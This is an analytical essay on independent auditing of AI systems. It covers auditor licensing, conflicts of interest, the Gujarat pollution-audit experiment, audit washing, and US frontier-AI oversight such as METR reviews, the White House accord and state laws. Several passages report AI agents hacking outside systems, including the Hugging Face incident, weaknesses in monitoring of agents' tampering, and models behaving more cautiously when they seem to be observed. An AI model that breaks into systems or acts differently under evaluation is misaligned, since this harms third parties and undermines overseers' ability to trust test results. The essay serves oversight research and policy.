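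The UK government has taken a more gradual approach. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assurance work requires. These would provide a basis for certifying or registering professionals later. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

The main objection to a compulsory licence is that it could shut out small groups that are good at the work. A university laboratory may have excellent model testers but nobody with ten days' experience of management-system audits. Insurance could be another barrier. According to NABCB's form, ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification firm to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. If a licence for frontier auditors copied that rule, a nonprofit with thirty staff might be unable to audit a developer with billions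 in revenue, while a global accounting firm would have no difficulty. An early licence would also favour today's methods, and its examination might cover tests that the newest models have already made useless.

The case for an entry requirement is that buyers who can't judge quality tend to choose on price. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." Established firms gain from barriers to entry, but New York's audits suggest the problem is real.

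Brundage and colleagues offer limited roles to people without accreditation, which answers part of the objection because a small group could test models without meeting every requirement for a lead auditor. But the group would depend on a large firm to hire it. Organisations would be more independent if they could be accredited for particular tasks. A laboratory that reliably finds planted faults in models could be accredited for that alone and sign its own findings, without having to show that it can audit a company's board minutes.

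## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A competent auditor can still mislead the public if an honest report would lose it the client. In most audit markets, the organization being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. AI audits mostly follow this pattern. Employers and vendors hire the auditors for New York's bias audits, and online platforms hire their own auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act.

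### How the pressure works

Suppose the vendor of the nurse-screening tool described earlier asks three firms to bid for an audit. One plans to test nurses trained abroad as a separate group, which would reveal that the tool wrongly rejects one in ten of them. The other two plan to test all nurses together. The vendor can avoid that finding by hiring one of those two, without asking anyone to hide anything.

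The vendor can also narrow the audit's scope, for instance by having the auditor examine only applications in English. If the auditor still finds a problem, the vendor will see it in the draft report, which auditees normally check for factual errors. "The tool wrongly rejects 10% of nurses trained abroad" might then become "the vendor could further improve results for some applicants".

An auditor that also sells consulting to its clients has more to lose from a negative opinion. If a firm earns $50,000 from the audit and hopes to sell the same client $300,000 of advice, a negative opinion puts $350,000 at risk. The firm may also be judging its own work. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it is now reviewing.

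Lenient audits can become more common even if no auditor lowers its standards. Suppose 100 vendors have faulty tools, and half the audit firms are strict enough to fail them. Each vendor picks a firm at random, keeps it if the tool passes, and switches to another random firm the next year if the tool fails. About 50 of the tools pass in the first year, 75 in the second, and 88 in the third.

Such shopping is hard to recognise from outside. The social media platform X replaced its auditor after a very critical report, but companies also change auditors because of price or poor work. Credit ratings provide better evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when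 the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Even an evaluator funded by charitable grants needs developers' permission to test their next models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to soften their criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk.

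### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce these conflicts comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban dishonest firms, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about $480 on average for an audit, while auditing a typical plant properly would have cost the auditor roughly $800. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

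Working with the regulator, they changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The change lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days later.
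- In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants without warning the auditors.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93% of the ordinary plants met the legal limit for dust from boilers, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell. The auditors seem to have invented passing figures and kept them close to the limit so that they wouldn't look odd.

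Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings at the ordinary plants within the limits, while auditors reported about 85%. This gap of 29 percentage points is a measure of false reporting, and it was 23 points, or about 80%, smaller under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

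Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because they gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to spend money on cleaning up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

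The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each part contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and back-checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient audit firm.

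They tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the study's funders, describes how the researchers promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. But the experiment lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

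### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises in AI audits, but the remedy is harder to apply. A back-check works because two honest people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Some AI findings can be checked this way. A second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same hiring records, or rerun a fixed test on a saved copy of a model. But whether a platform has done enough to protect elections is a matter of judgment, and two honest auditors may disagree. In such cases, a bonus for matching the second auditor could reward audit firms for giving the conventional answer.

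Back-checks also work better when each auditor has many clients. If every false report has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who files ten of them has an 89% chance of at least one back-check. An auditor whose only client is a frontier developer, and who files one false report, would have an 80% chance of avoiding a back-check. Someone would therefore have to check every audit of this kind, or at least the main findings in each.

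Randomly assigning auditors requires enough interchangeable firms. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, but few organisations could lead the audit of a frontier developer. A new auditor would also need months to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when clients are this complex.

New York's bias audits look like the best place to try the Gujarat system. The calculation is standard, many tools need an audit, and the city could recalculate a random fifth of the results. More accurate figures might still change little, because the city sets no minimum ratio. The Gujarat plants cut pollution mainly where they risked penalties.

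### Enron and the PIP implants

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so it had a great deal to lose by objecting.

In response, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, though companies still pay their auditors. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Duflo and colleagues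 note that Congress did not require this.

The second case involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which inspected and certified PIP's quality system for years. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants, and it announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

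The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. An EU regulation on medical devices, adopted the same year, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The EU also uses notified bodies for AI, so those that inspect an AI provider's quality system should sometimes test the product without warning too.

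### Testing the remedies

Both reforms made bad audits easier to detect but left the auditee paying. Proposals for AI include similar measures and some that go further.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The client's control over the fee | The client can still shop around if it chooses the firm |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping, and the threat of replacement | Needs several capable firms and a competent regulator |
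| Rotation of firms | Familiarity, and hope of income for many years | The client may choose a more lenient successor |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the client, or loyalty to a former employer | Shrinks a small pool of experts |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Hidden ties | The ties remain |
| Auditor liability | The financial attraction of careless work | Injured people must prove negligence, and auditors may avoid risky clients |
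| "Auditor of auditors" | The low chance of being caught | The client still chooses and pays |

Gujarat's old system shows that the milder remedies can fail. It combined certified auditors, a three-year limit and the threat of a ban, yet auditors routinely filed false reports. The DSA has comparable safeguards. An auditor may not sell related consulting to a platform for a year before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. None of these rules prevents a platform from dropping a strict auditor after one year.

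Limiting the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client would help, but is awkward to apply to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If one firm audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees and had no other clients, each company would provide 17% of the firm's income. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or having auditors take on other kinds of work.

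They are also flexible about cooling-off periods. A recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task for the audit but not lead it. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the lead auditor knows enough to question the former employee's conclusions. They say lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company, while other team members should disclose theirs.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", an AI version of the PCAOB, that could fine audit firms and withdraw their accreditation. Governments would approve its standards, and several of them could appoint and remove board members. Many board members would come from outside the AI and audit industries, to keep those industries from capturing it. The body would do the job of the back-checks in Gujarat only if it repeated some of the auditors' tests, because an inspector who only reads the auditor's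 files would probably not notice a made-up result.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and business customers as possible sources of payment. They do not choose one, though they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits because they pay for accidents. But an insurer cares most about losses its policies cover, which may not include harm to a rejected job applicant or damage to an election.

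Who chooses the auditor seems to matter more than who pays. A company that pays into a pool and then picks its own auditor can still shop for a lenient one. If a regulator picks the auditor and fixes the fee, the company can pay without gaining much influence. The EU does part of this for a small group of biometric systems, where the Commission assigns the notified body and the company pays it. In Gujarat the money came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a system in which the plants paid.

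### The case for letting auditees choose and pay

The present arrangement is easy to expand. A company that needs an audit can buy one without waiting for a regulator to find the money or assign a firm, and taxpayers don't have to cover the cost. The company can also look for specialists who understand its product. A regulator with few technical staff might assign the wrong firm, or give in to political pressure and assign a weak one.

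Defenders of the arrangement also argue that auditors have a reputation to protect, since opinions from a firm known for approving anything would be worthless, and that negligent work could lead to lawsuits. Even in Gujarat, a companion study by the same four researchers found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Duflo and colleagues add that reputation should work better in markets with a few large firms, but they point out that recent US history suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without regulation.

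The argument is strongest when the customer wants to know the truth. A bank deciding whether to rely on an AI model has a reason to insist on a respected auditor, which gives the developer a reason to hire one. A company that needs an audit only to satisfy a law may prefer a lenient auditor. Liability is slow to solve this problem. Women with PIP implants were still fighting TÜV Rheinland in court more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

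### Audit washing

Audit washing means advertising a narrow audit as if it had cleared the whole product or company, and it can happen even when the auditor has done nothing wrong.

In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that the audit firm ORCAA had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and wrote in *Fast Company* that it did not support so broad a claim. ORCAA had looked at one specific use of the assessments, and had not examined the facial analysis and predictions of job performance that critics had attacked. An employer who read only the announcement could easily have thought the audit covered them.

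Audit washing becomes more harmful if an audit also brings legal benefits. Some people have proposed protecting AI developers from certain lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified firms would leave almost everyone else worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

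A clear statement of scope in the audit report helps only those who read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should confirm that the summary is fair. The contract could extend this to press releases and sales material, and allow the auditor to correct false claims in public. An auditor that hopes to keep the client might still stay silent, so this right would be more useful if the client could not replace the auditor.

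## Audits of frontier AI developers in the United States

Frontier developers also choose their own outside assessors. No US law yet requires them to use any, though Illinois will require audits from 2028. Until then, the company mostly decides what an outsider may examine and publish.

### The assessments developers had accepted by late 2026

The most common kind of audit tests a single model around the time of its release. AISI and its American counterpart run these tests for governments, and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research also run them. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes audits of this kind, in which outsiders repeat some of the developer's tests or attack the model's safeguards.

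METR also reviews the arguments companies make about safety. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that argument using unpublished material from the company. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the model was dangerous.

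For an earlier review, in 2025, METR received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence that Claude Opus 4 had stayed below a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm, in an "assurance checklist", facts that METR's assessment would depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers had to trust its account of them, which in turn depended on Anthropic having answered accurately.

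METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence on how well the companies control their AI agents. METR wanted to know whether an agent could deliberately cause harm inside the company, why it might try, and whether it would have the opportunity. METR gave each company a private report. The company could then decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public version.

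That is a reasonable compromise, but it gives the company more influence than it may seem to. Suppose METR finds that a company's monitoring misses 40% of harmful actions, and the company refuses to release the figure. METR can still write that the monitoring is weak, but readers can't judge how weak, and the company can call the criticism vague.

In another exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise was small, but it tested whether controls work rather than whether a document describes them. METR has also published a brief investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic in October 2026.

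### Which level of assurance this amounts to

A test of one model over a few weeks reaches at most AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. METR's reviews have some features of AAL-2, such as access to unpublished safety documents and internal models, but seem closer to AAL-1 overall. An AAL-2 audit would also cover training data, computing records and whether the deployed model is the one that was audited. METR's reviews focus on particular risks or arguments and rely on the company's word for some important facts.

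Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 audits would be feasible by mid-2026. This evidence suggests that developers had not bought a complete one by the end of that year, although parts of their work with METR came close.

### Permanent evaluators at Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. It proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered in September 2026 to start with itself.

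Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* sets out the terms under which evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

On paper, this approaches the access and duration of AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues did not expect to be feasible before early 2027. To reach that level, evaluators would need to be able to see all the company's models and any relevant record, and have time to use them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

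Evaluators who work beside the staff can question them every day, but may also become their friends. Chiodo worries about this, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the right to redact. Anthropic has legitimate secrets, so a ban on all redactions would probably keep evaluators away from the most useful material. It would be better to let someone outside the company decide disputed redactions, and to have the report state the number of redactions and the grounds for them.

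Testing a model from inside the company may also affect the results. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator using a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, which is another reason to repeat some tests through anonymous customer accounts.

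The slowdown gives these evaluators a fairly clear claim to check. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. An evaluator could compare that date with records of the company's chip use. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the evaluator would first need a definition of when an experiment is large enough to count as training the next model.

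Developers can also reduce voluntary access. Anthropic had worked with AISI before, but it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI later included the model in its simulated cybersecurity tests, so the refusal only delayed this outside check. Findings made after release are less useful because customers already have the model.

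### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It followed a series of incidents in which models under test had broken into outside systems. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

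1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
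4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from both sets of auditors and makes sure problems get fixed.

This closely resembles how large companies organise financial controls, and the design is sensible. The outside auditor reports to directors who don't run the AI programme, so an engineer under pressure to release a model would find it harder to suppress the auditor's report.

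The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duties itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised industry self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

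*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on some dates. Stan reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board is less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent committee review its compliance by the same date.

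### What the accord leaves open

Desai points out that the accord does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Neither Stan nor the Jerusalem Post names a firm that any of the six companies has hired.

The timing is also a problem because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards will be the company's internal ones, so a company with easy standards could pass more easily than one with strict standards. The companies may eventually agree on common criteria through their meetings, but they would still be writing the criteria for their own audits.

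The auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether internal controls work, but the December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". A firm could assess controls by reviewing records and testing a sample of alerts, while monitoring model safety might require testing every important model for as long as the company uses it.

A company could report that it had kept a commitment to hire an external auditor after paying an accounting firm to spend two weeks reading its policies. Another could report the same after giving three specialist evaluators a year to work, access to its internal models and permission to attack its monitoring. Only the second company would learn much about its controls.

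The accord sets no completion date for the audits. If each company signs a contract on 31 December and the audit takes a year, the board committee could hold its January review without any findings from the auditor. The accord also doesn't require publication, so a board could receive a damning report and reveal only that an audit had taken place.

The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he expected the companies to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies have some reason to keep their word. For example, customers or investors could sue a firm that advertised an audit it never had. But a slow, shallow audit would probably not break any promise in the accord.

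### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure than the accord but does not require an audit. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether safeguards work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

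A developer could apparently meet SB 53's requirement to disclose its use of outside evaluators by reporting that it had used none. The law is still useful to auditors because a developer must follow the framework it publishes, so an auditor can check the developer's conduct against that framework. If the framework promises an outside test before each release and the company skips one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules give a cautious company a reason to promise less.

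Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's approach more closely. From January 2027, large developers must describe their use of third parties, but they do not have to commission an independent audit. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, including by reading what they publish.

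California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger requirement in SB 1047, which would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Illinois has now adopted a version of that requirement, but still lets the developer pick the auditor.

### Proposals in Congress and Anthropic's draft

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

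The proposals differ on how the government would use these powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It resembles Anthropic's scheme for permanent evaluators, except that companies could not choose the evaluators or end the arrangement.

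Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

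Both disputed choices have a rationale. Requiring a licence could exclude small groups of capable testers, and a court can protect a company from a politically motivated ban. But the test of imminent catastrophe fits poorly with what auditors usually find. An auditor might discover, for example, that a company's monitoring misses half of its AI agents' attempts to tamper with security. That is a serious weakness even if nobody can identify an imminent disaster, but the government might be unable to act until it had led to something worse.

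### Who should do the checking

Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors under public oversight. So does the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after working on policy at OpenAI. AVERI promotes audits but doesn't sell them.

Audit firms make some of the same recommendations. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar appeal in Federal News Network. Both companies would profit from accreditation rules that they already meet and new competitors do not. AVERI, which does not sell audits, also supports accreditation, so the idea should not be dismissed. But the firms' financial interest is a good reason not to let them write the entry requirements.

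Desai points to one product already on the market. The American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC jointly offer an examination of a company's controls and a certification that includes quarterly tests of its AI agents. The service at least combines the skills of accountants and technical testers, but it is unclear whether it would satisfy the accord.

Private evaluators also face doubts about their independence. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The tie does not show that the investigation was biased, but such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. This makes published methods more important, because readers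 can use them to judge the work themselves.

Supporters of government testing can argue that a public agency needs no fee from the developer and may know about secret threats. The present system is weak because the agency needs the company's consent. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models up to 30 days before release, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. That concern is likely to recur whenever a government tester wants more time.

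The White House prefers self-regulation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump argued frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Developers do know their systems best, can act faster than a legislature and have a lot to lose from an accident. Yet Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety concerns from their own staff months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. The company apparently had the expertise it needed, and an internal team with the same expertise could meet the same resistance unless the board committee is willing to overrule management.

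Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an option between these positions, an industry organisation that would test models before release. The idea came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by the brokers it regulates. US brokers generally have to join the Authority, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version without compulsory membership or a supervisor would be much weaker.

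Private auditors under public supervision seem best suited to the accord's immediate purpose, which is checking companies' internal controls. The work takes months inside a company and a mix of skills that few agencies have. Government testers are better placed to judge models that could help with attacks on national security. Neither can replace the company's own monitoring, because an outsider who visits for a few weeks can't watch for agent misbehavior around the clock.

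### What a bad finding can lead to

| Arrangement | What an unfavourable finding can trigger |
|---|---|
| Voluntary assessment | Publication on the agreed terms; the company decides whether to act |
| White House accord | The company fixes the problem under the board committee's oversight; no penalty if it doesn't |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing by itself; a penalty is possible if it reveals a breach of the law or the company's published framework |
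| June 2026 executive order | Discussion with the developer; no power to block a release |
| Three proposals in Congress | The government could block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government could ask a court to block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Companies therefore risk intervention, but there are no public criteria an auditor could use to tell them beforehand whether their model would pass.

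Audit findings can also matter in court. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. If an auditor had warned a company of the weakness behind such an incident, the audit report could help plaintiffs show that the company knew about it. This gives a company a strong reason to fix what its auditor finds, but it may also tempt the company to hire an auditor who is unlikely to look for such weaknesses.
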